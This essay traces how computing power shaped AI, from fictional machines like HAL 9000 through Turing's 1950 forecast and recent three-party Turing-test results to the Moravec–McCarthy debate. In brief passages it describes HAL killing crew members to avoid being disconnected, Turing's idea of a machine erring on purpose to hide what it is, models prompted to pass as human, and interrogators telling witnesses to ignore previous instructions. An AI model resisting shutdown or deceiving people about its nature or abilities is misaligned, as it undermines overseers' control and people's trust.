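# Computing power and the step from imagined thinking machines to working AI

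## Thinking machines in fiction, and how computing power is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do what people do by thinking, such as understanding a sentence, recognising a face or planning a journey. Writers imagined such machines long before engineers had the parts to build them. Samuel Butler speculated about machines developing minds in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". The best-remembered character in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is a talking computer.

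Workable methods also appeared early. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks (programs built from many simple, adjustable units loosely modelled on nerve cells). *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies technological progress, counts both among the foundations of current AI systems. But no machine could hold an open-ended conversation with a stranger until the 2020s.

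How much of the long delay between imagining thinking machines and building them came from a lack of computing power, and how much from a lack of ideas, data or money?

### Design or size

Fiction offered two rough answers to the question of what a machine mind needs before anyone could test them. One is that it needs a special design, which somebody has to find. In *R.U.R.*, a scientist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter. A younger Rossum, who is an engineer, strips the design down to what a worker needs, and a factory then makes robots in huge numbers. The robots depend on the formula rather than on better machinery, so when one of the characters burns the manuscript, nobody can make another robot. Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which began in 1940, also depend on a special design, the "positronic brain", a globe of spongy platinum and iridium whose workings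 Asimov never explained.

In other stories, a machine wakes up once it is large enough. The best-known example is Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). The authorities on the Moon keep extending Mike so that it can take on more jobs, and it wakes when, by Heinlein's count, it has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives other examples. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers link all the computers in the universe and get something alarmingly greater than the parts. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), the world's telephone network comes alive.

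Much early fiction offered no theory of how a machine would become intelligent. According to the Encyclopedia, writers tended to assume that intelligence would follow once engineers had worked out how to build a robot or a computer. A. E. van Vogt's Games Machine, from 1945, for example, does little more than assess job applicants, yet it has a will of its own.

Faster computers bring a thinking machine closer only if size is enough to produce a mind, without a special design. In that case, the machine would arrive once the computer industry could build a large enough computer, even if no one understood how its mind worked.

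### HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001*, is a useful case because its creators tried to make it realistic and computer scientists later checked their work. HAL talks with the crew, plays chess and reads lips. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills four of the five people aboard.

Stanley Kubrick, the director, and Clarke, his co-writer on the screenplay, sought advice from researchers, including Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of the field. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to look at computer graphics, hoping to make much of the film with them. Kubrick then decided that animators were better, and they drew the flickering computer screens by hand. He also asked whether computers would speak coherently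 by 2001. Minsky remembered answering that their voices would be very good, "but I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well." He told this story some forty-five years later, knowing what computers could do by 2001, so it is weak evidence of what he expected at the time. His influence on the film is easier to establish. David Stork, a machine vision specialist who has written about *2001* for decades, says only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on how it portrays computing.

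The other adviser was I. J. (Jack) Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 he argued that a machine cleverer than people could design one cleverer still. The Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference on computer chess, lists both men as advisers on HAL and on self-replicating machines, and notes that the film and the book refer to them.

*Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001) quotes the passage in Clarke's novel, published a few months after the film, that explains how engineers made HAL. Clarke imagined three breakthroughs. Vacuum tubes made the first electronic computers possible in the 1940s, solid-state electronics matured in the 1960s, and in the 1980s researchers learned to generate neural networks automatically, which let them grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. HAL falls somewhere between Rossum's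 robots and Mike because it needs two generations of better hardware and then the discovery of a way to grow a mind without designing its details. Real neural networks gained some following in the software industry of the 1980s, but companies found them hard to use and saw little return on them.

In the novel, HAL starts work on 12 January 1997. Stork marked the date with *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of sixteen chapters in which specialists compared HAL with the machines of their day. *HAL Origins* (Stork, Campbell and Kurzweil, 1997), a selection of those chapters, covers chess and speech in detail.

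Real computers came close to HAL at chess, at least in strength. Murray Campbell had helped to build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, although Kasparov won the match. Campbell found that Kubrick and Clarke had copied the film's game from one between two undistinguished players in Hamburg in 1913, so he was not surprised that HAL plays as a person would. HAL sets a trap that would lose it the advantage against a stronger opponent than the astronaut Frank Poole. Two moves before the end shown on screen, it plays a winning move where Deep Blue would have found a checkmate one move shorter. Deep Blue could search up to 200 million positions a second, but it did not set traps because it always assumed that its opponent would find the best reply.

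Ray Kurzweil, who sold speech-recognition software, tested his own program on some of the film's soundtrack. He had not trained it on the voice of Dave Bowman, the other astronaut, and it had to choose among 40,000 words and phrases. It recognised the four short replies he tried, and then the name "HAL" five times running as Dave grew increasingly desperate. The test was easy because two of the four replies were "Sure" and Kurzweil had trained the program on the other two in another voice. The program could also cope only with speakers who paused between words or brief phrases. The result was still an achievement by the standards of the time. Garfinkel (1997) reported in *2001 Double Take*, a feature in *Wired* magazine, that AT&T had needed more than forty years of research to build a telephone system that could recognise six words and phrases, among them "collect", "operator" and "yes".

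An actor, Douglas Rain, provided HAL's voice. Real synthesisers handled single words and short phrases adequately but made whole sentences sound mechanical. Kim Silverman, who worked on synthetic speech at Apple, told Garfinkel that how a person says something depends on what it means, so a program that does not understand a sentence will stress the wrong parts of it. Computer vision had a similar problem. Laboratories had programs that could follow people around a room, and others that could match a full-face photograph against a few hundred stored faces with success rates in the 90 percent range. But Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University said he could write a program to find one particular helmet, but not one to recognise helmets in general. Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene would be one of the last mental tasks computers would do well.

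Clarke had thought lipreading implausible and had not wanted it in the film, but researchers were using it to supplement sound. Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, reports that seeing the speaker's mouth could reduce speech recognisers' error rates by 10 to 50 percent.

The widest gap was in understanding. Kurzweil recalled a program from 1963 that found four readings of "Time flies like an arrow", including one in which insects called "time flies" are fond of arrows. Rejecting that reading takes some knowledge of time, flies and arrows. By 1997, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues had spent more than thirteen years entering such knowledge by hand into a database called Cyc, which held more than two million assertions, such as that once you are dead, you stay dead. In 1983 Lenat had expected Cyc to be ready to learn English on its own after ten years, but by 1997 he was hoping for 2001.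 Stork concluded that researchers had matched or passed HAL on tasks they could define narrowly, but fell far short in language and common sense, which they could not define that way.

In 2026, commercial AI systems hold fluent spoken conversations, describe almost any photograph and answer questions that require common sense. Chess programs beat every human player. AI systems still make many errors when lipreading without sound, and nobody has put a machine in sole charge of a crewed spacecraft.

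The 1997 contributors disagreed about why HAL did not exist. Stork told Garfinkel that the hardware was available and that a network of a few hundred supercomputers could do the job. He said researchers had not yet got the "organization, software, structure, programming, and learning" right. Minsky blamed his colleagues for abandoning the general principles of learning and reasoning for small practical projects, and put HAL between four and four hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that raw power would not be enough, but wrote that computers in neither 1997 nor 2001 would have the speed and memory that a HAL needed. The disagreement is partly about the amount of computing power, so it helps to have units for measuring it.

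### The units of compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works, as kilometres per hour measure speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to guess which is meant. People in the field use "compute" to mean the amount of calculation that a program uses or that somebody has available.

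Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Training it took around 700,000 operations, according to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023). A machine running at 500 FLOP per second would do this in about 23 minutes. Henshall estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty billion billion times as many.

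The table shows how machine speeds have changed. Three of the figures come from MIT FutureTech, and the Cray-1 figure is the peak speed that histories of the machine usually give.

| Machine | Year | FLOP per second | Multiple of ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, built for the US Army | 1946 | 500 | 1 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 320,000 |
| Titan supercomputer | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 54 trillion |
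| Nvidia H100, a single AI chip | 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 trillion |

One H100 does about two trillion times as many calculations per second as ENIAC did (1.98 × 10¹²). That is 41 doublings in 76 years, or one about every 22 months. Titan was faster than a single H100 only because it combined a roomful of processors, and 27 H100s would match its speed.

The comparison is rough. Titan's figure is for numbers stored in 64 bits, while the H100's is for numbers stored in 16, which are less precise but good enough for neural networks. Both figures are also peak speeds, which real programs do not reach. MIT FutureTech assumes that a training run would reach 40 percent of the peak on an H100 and 25 percent on Titan (according to the essay, two language models rated the 25 percent as reasonable).

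A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. During training, the program repeatedly makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total FLOP this process takes. Inference compute is the FLOP the trained model uses each time it produces an answer.

A rule of thumb connects these quantities for language models. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. So a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens needs about

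*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 500, or 10¹⁴ FLOP. The developer could generate sixty billion such answers with the compute used for training.

This bears on the disagreement over HAL. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 ran at a little over 10¹² FLOP per second, so three hundred of them, a fair reading of Stork's "few hundred", would have reached about 3 × 10¹⁴. If we ignore memory limits and the difficulty of connecting the machines, they could have produced that 500-token answer in a third of a second. MIT FutureTech puts the training compute of a leading present-day model at around 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken the same machines more than 10,000 years at full speed. So Stork may have been right that the hardware of 1997 could run a HAL, and Kurzweil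 may have been right that it could not have produced one. This assumes the methods of the 2020s, and a better method might need far less computation.

Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. MIT FutureTech's cost estimates, which cover construction and electricity for the two older machines and rental for the H100, allow a calculation in today's money. A dollar bought about 12,000 FLOP on ENIAC, 8 × 10¹⁵ on Titan, and 9.5 × 10¹⁷ on a rented H100. That is a gain of about 720 billion times between 1946 and 2012, and of 114 times since. (The essay gives the first gain as 719 trillion, but its own dollar figures do not support that.)

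### Ideas, hardware, data and money

MIT FutureTech lists four advantages that today's developers have over earlier ones: better ideas, more data, more efficient hardware, and more money to spend on hardware and data. Henshall lists three factors: compute, data and algorithms. The lists are compatible because the compute a developer can use equals the money spent on hardware multiplied by the hardware's price-performance.

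Hardware and spending grew at different times. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch, told Henshall that falling prices increased the compute in AI systems for decades, but that researchers were more interested in new techniques than in using more compute. Most of them expected diminishing returns from bigger models. Around 2010 they began to see that this was wrong, and spending rose sharply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train.

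MIT FutureTech concludes that for most of the past seventy years, hardware efficiency was what held AI back. The gains in price-performance make that plausible, but its comparison of those gains with the growth of spending is less convincing. It says investment grew 1.5-fold a year up to 2012 and has grown 4.3-fold a year since. Growth of 1.5-fold a year from 1946 to 2012 would be a 400-billion-fold increase, which would put spending on an AI project in 1946 at a minute fraction of a cent. Those rates look like growth in total training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

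Data has grown as well. The perceptron learned from six examples, while language models learn from text that developers collect from across the internet. Ideas are harder to count, but one way to measure them is by the compute they save. A new method that gets the same result with half the FLOP is equivalent to doubling the compute budget. Henshall cites Epoch's estimate that better algorithms contribute one such doubling every nine months.

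Credit is hard to divide among the inputs because they depend on each other. An internet-sized collection of text could not exist without cheap computers and memory in hundreds of millions of homes. Ideas may depend on hardware too, since researchers have to run a method to find out whether it is any good. MIT FutureTech quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the speed of ordinary computers kept neural networks small. The essay argues that with faster machines, good results would have come sooner, shown researchers which directions were promising, and attracted more people and money. If so, a lack of compute caused some of the apparent shortage of ideas.

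That claim is counterfactual, and the actual history can be read differently. Garfinkel wrote in 1997 that the AI researchers of the 1960s had believed they lacked only computers fast enough to run their programs. Thirty years later, he wrote, they had much faster computers and had learned that the approaches themselves were wrong.

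## Turing's 1950 forecast and the programs that later passed his test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) predicted that the machines would be ready in time and that writing the program would be the hard part. The researchers whom Garfinkel described thought instead that they had the right programs and were waiting for faster machines. Turing had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in 1936, and by 1950 he was at Manchester University, where engineers had built an early electronic computer that stored its program in memory. He put numbers and a date on his prediction, and researchers have since run close versions of the experiment he had in mind.

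### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he has the machine compete with a man. In what people now call the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

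Typing hides voices and faces but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imagined witness takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

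Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool interrogators in at least 30 percent of games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool them in 50 percent, because interrogators would be guessing at random.

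### Storage, speed and the program

Any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough storage and time. Turing had proved this for idealised machines, so the game required only enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, not a new kind of computer. He estimated all three in the last part of the paper.

Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing leaned toward the lower values. He thought the brain used most of its storage for visual memories and very little for the higher kinds of thinking, so he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The Manchester machine held about 165,000 bits, so 10⁹ was some 6,000 times its capacity, although he thought 10⁷ was already practicable.

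Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough. Their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety. This is the weakest step in his argument because it compares only the speed of individual parts. A brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, whereas those computers did more or less one thing at a time. The roboticist Hans Moravec later estimated that matching a brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. ENIAC performed about 500 operations a second.

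Turing called the remaining problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the program if they discarded nothing. His arithmetic is right, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits. With weekends and holidays off, the total is nearer 7.5 × 10⁸, which is close enough for a rough estimate. The assumption that the sixty people would know what to write is more doubtful, partly because of Lenat's slow progress with Cyc.

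### The child machine

Turing also wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be short. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try an altered version. Evolution works in a similar way, but Turing expected the experimenter to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably choose a change to fix it.

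Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. Turing had taught a machine a few things this way, though he admitted that his teaching had been too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who could learn a poem only by guessing its text, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So Turing wanted the teacher to also give the machine facts and orders in a symbolic language.

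Much of this anticipates machine learning. Reinforcement learning, now a standard method, uses rewards much as Turing defined them. He expected that the teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the pupil, which is true of the people who train large neural networks today. He also expected a taught machine to make humanlike mistakes without anyone programming them in. His point about information still applies, since language models learn mostly by predicting text, where every word supplies a correction, and developers use rewards mainly afterwards.

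In one version of Turing's plan for teaching a machine, it would start with a complete system of logic built in. If a teacher told it "Do your homework now", it would store the order as a proposition, combine it with the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and deduce that it should start. This design is closer to the logic-based AI of later decades than to a neural network. Turing did not claim to know which approach would work, and recommended trying several.

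### Attempts before 2025

By 2000 an ordinary new home computer had roughly 10⁹ bits of working memory and far more on its disk. Engineers had shrunk components far beyond what Turing had imagined, as his biographer Andrew Hodges points out in *The Turing Test, 1950* (The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook). But nobody had written a program that could pass Turing's test. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and filling in stock replies. PARRY used similar methods in 1972 to play a patient with schizophrenia. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for such programs, reserved its grand prize for a program that passed the test robustly. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded it, and the contest ended in 2020.

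In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled a third of the judges. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) recounts that Goostman pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. A third meets Turing's 30 percent, but posing as a foreign child gave the chatbot an excuse for odd English and for not knowing things.

Language models have passed for human more often than earlier programs. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model and then said which it was. Players were right in only 60 percent of the games against a model. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), Jones, Rathi and colleagues allowed five minutes. Participants took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time and ELIZA 22 percent,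 though they recognised real people as human more often than they mistook either program for one.

These games were easier for the machine than Turing's because the interrogator questioned only one witness and could not compare it with a person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90 percent of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's test

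*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results came out in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

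The researchers mainly tested GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, each with two sets of instructions, or prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the program as the human.

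| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it played against. Turing's forecast required a much lower rate, 30 percent. Over all games, both newer models exceeded that rate even with the minimal prompt, although neither did so among the undergraduates. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of it among the online workers. This suggests that 30 percent is a weak standard, which is a good reason to use Jones and Bergen's 50 percent instead.

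The researchers later repeated the test with 205 online workers and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama won 56 percent, while ELIZA fell to 17 percent.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran an independent test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because training data contains much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and when judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. The sample is small enough that judges with a true success rate of two in three could have produced this result by chance.

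### What a pass shows

If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, the reason may be that they were careless. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and their interrogators usually spotted it. Llama's pass among the undergraduates is still uncertain, because it won 49 of 108 games, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent. GPT-4.5's result is more secure, since interrogators who were guessing would not have chosen it as the human 73 percent of the time.

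Another objection is that the researchers helped the models appear human by writing the persona. Benjamin Bergen partly agrees. He said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. The Finnish test gives them some support, because the researchers showed ChatGPT the human players' description of the game and had it write its own prompt. But they also added a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's, which removed one possible clue.

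The more serious disagreement is over whether the game measures intelligence. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) summarises a long-standing criticism that success may reflect human culture and style more than general ability. The transcripts partly support this. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human, as Turing's wrong sum suggests. Bergen now says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

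Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, because to win half its games a machine must seem more human than half of its human rivals. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the model had instructions to play a shy teenager who uses slang, while the human witnesses did not. The researchers themselves suggest that people might have matched the model if given the same instructions.

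The interrogators were also amateurs. Those who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions were right more often, so trained interrogators might do better. But Turing required that the judge "should not be expert about machines", as quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024). Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces most of the common criticisms of the test, including the complaint that people are easily fooled, to Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) argues for keeping Turing's original benchmark, how often interrogators go wrong when a man imitates a woman. Jones and Bergen did not run that comparison.

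Even so, programs can now do something that Turing expected by 2000 and that no program in 2000 could do. This makes it possible to compare what they needed with his estimates.

### Turing's numbers against Llama's

Llama is the best model for this comparison because Meta published it, whereas OpenAI has not said how large GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 is. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits. His figure was itself about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine, so on a logarithmic scale it is roughly halfway between that machine and Llama.

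Turing was much less accurate about speed. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, Llama needs 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of one. At ENIAC's speed that would take 51 years, about the whole period his forecast covered.

Training takes far more computation. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. ENIAC would have needed 2.4 × 10¹⁵ years, well over a hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

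Turing's proposal helps explain the error. His remarks about speed concern a machine that plays the game, which is all it has to do if sixty programmers have already written its program. A child machine also has to learn, so the computer does work that the programmers would otherwise have done. Turing assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. A child hears something like a hundred million words by adolescence, and Llama's training text was about a hundred thousand times as long.

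### Could 10⁹ bits be enough?

Llama shows that 6.5 × 10¹² bits are enough, but a much smaller program might also be enough, so Llama's size does not prove Turing wrong about storage. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient test because its 124 million parameters take up 9.9 × 10⁸ bits at 8 bits each, almost exactly Turing's figure. It writes grammatical English on most subjects. But it would be a poor witness in Turing's test because it soon loses track of the subject and contradicts itself, and because it was trained to continue text rather than to answer questions.

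Newer models of about that size perform better. SmolLM2-135M, which the AI company Hugging Face released in late 2024, takes up 1.1 × 10⁹ bits at 8 bits per parameter. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage from four choices, it scores about 42 percent, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-2 small and 25 percent for guessing. Google's Gemma 3 270M, from August 2025, fits into about the same space at 4 bits per parameter. It follows roughly half of the instructions in a standard test of simple, checkable requests, such as a limit on the number of words. Google says it did not design the model for complex conversation.

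SmolLM2 improved on GPT-2 small with almost no extra storage. Hugging Face trained the newer model on about two trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. ENIAC would have needed a hundred billion years to do that much computation. So even if Turing's storage figure turns out to be right, his view of speed is wrong for any program that learns the way these do.

A model of 10⁹ bits might pass Turing's test. Llama stores several languages, a lot of computer code and much of an encyclopaedia's content, but five minutes of small talk uses hardly any of it. A witness playing a shy teenager does not have to know much. ELIZA needs well under a thousandth of the storage Turing forecast, and it still won almost a quarter of its games.

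However, an interrogator may ask about anything, and small models are bad at staying consistent and making sense of unexpected questions. GPT-4o is certainly far larger than 10⁹ bits, and with the minimal prompt it did no better than ELIZA. None of the tests described here used a model as small as Turing's figure, let alone one trained to play a single character. If such a model passed, it would show that Turing's figure was enough, but a failure would show only that this particular model and its training were inadequate.

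## Moravec against McCarthy: was computing power or understanding missing?

Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough to play the imitation game. In May 1976 two members of Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory disagreed about whether the much faster computers of their day were fast enough to think. Hans Moravec was a graduate student trying to make a cart with a television camera drive itself around obstacles. His adviser, John McCarthy, directed the laboratory and had given artificial intelligence its name. On 12 May Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the laboratory's computer was about a millionth as powerful as a human brain, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. McCarthy wrote down his objections seventeen days later.

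### A million PDP-10s

The computer was a PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation machine that was standard in AI laboratories in the 1970s. It ran at just under 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

Moravec began by comparing it with human sight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each view as a picture of a million points. Near the retina, a layer of nerve cells performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed at least ten seconds for one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is a sixteenth of a million. A full picture would therefore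 take 160 seconds, and the human visual system is faster by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec cut his estimate by a factor of ten because a computer could skip operations that a particular part of a picture did not need. He then rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

For the whole brain, Moravec used a different measure, based on how many new states a system can reach and how quickly. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond. From any state, such a brain can reach 2 to the power of 40 billion others in a millisecond, which is 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second. In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. This gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second, which Moravec lowered to 8.5 million because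 many sequences of instructions have the same result. By this measure, the brain is 1.5 million times more powerful than the PDP-10 using the higher figure and 4.7 million times using the lower one, though Moravec gave the ratio as about a million.

The comparison is uneven because it counts every switch of a neuron but only whole instructions in the computer, and one instruction takes many switches. Moravec knew this, and calculated that a processor with 100,000 components, each able to switch in a ten-millionth of a second, could reach 10¹² bits per second if it were rewired for each new task, only 40 times less than the brain. In a revised version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he added that the rewired parts of perhaps a single PDP-10 could do the work of human vision. Most of the millionfold gap therefore comes from using a machine that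 is easy to reprogram. But researchers who do not yet know what program they want need that kind of machine, so the gap was real for them.

### The comparison with powered flight

Moravec thought animals showed that intelligence was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He especially liked the example of octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people had only a primitive net of nerves. In a film by Jacques Cousteau, an octopus works out how to uncork a glass bowl to reach the lobster inside. Moravec reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence more than once by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too.

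"With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. A designer with a weak engine has to get every detail right before leaving the ground, while one with a strong engine can start with a crude aircraft and improve it by flying it. Moravec thought that AI researchers were like the designer with the weak engine. They spent their effort looking for methods that needed little calculation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With more computing power, they could have run several wasteful methods, seen which worked best, and refined that one.

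Moravec accused influential colleagues of "scientific snobbery" for wanting AI to be like theoretical physics, in which a few people discover the laws and building the machines is then easy. He thought AI was more like rocketry, whose pioneers did not wait for universal laws of rocket construction. He also suspected that researchers avoided the subject of computing power for fear that AI could look impractical and lose its funding.

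The comparison with flight still has admirers. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post, quotes the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie, who likens the AI researchers of the 1970s to people building aircraft with flapping wings when they needed a plank with a huge engine. The history of flight fits this less well than Albanie suggests. Moravec's example of too little power was Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but Langley's unmanned steam models flew in 1896. His full-sized aircraft had a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, and it crashed twice in 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, and to shape a wing by testing models in a wind tunnel. So flight needed a certain amount of power, but a bigger engine could not make up for a bad design. The Wrights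 did learn from many cheap trials, though, and Moravec wanted computers that would make such trials possible in AI.

### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which is about a page long, McCarthy wrote that the field's ideas at the time might not produce human-level intelligence or vision with "even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. If the ideas are wrong, a faster machine only produces the wrong answer sooner. The 1963 program that Kurzweil remembered would have found its four readings of "Time flies like an arrow" more quickly on a better computer, but it would still have been unable to reject the one about insects.

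McCarthy also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force, meaning with a huge amount of simple calculation. McCarthy called this "simply false". He was also unconvinced by the argument that machines should use networks of neurons because animals do. He pointed out that evolution can reach only some of the designs open to an engineer, although he allowed that he might have misread Moravec on this.

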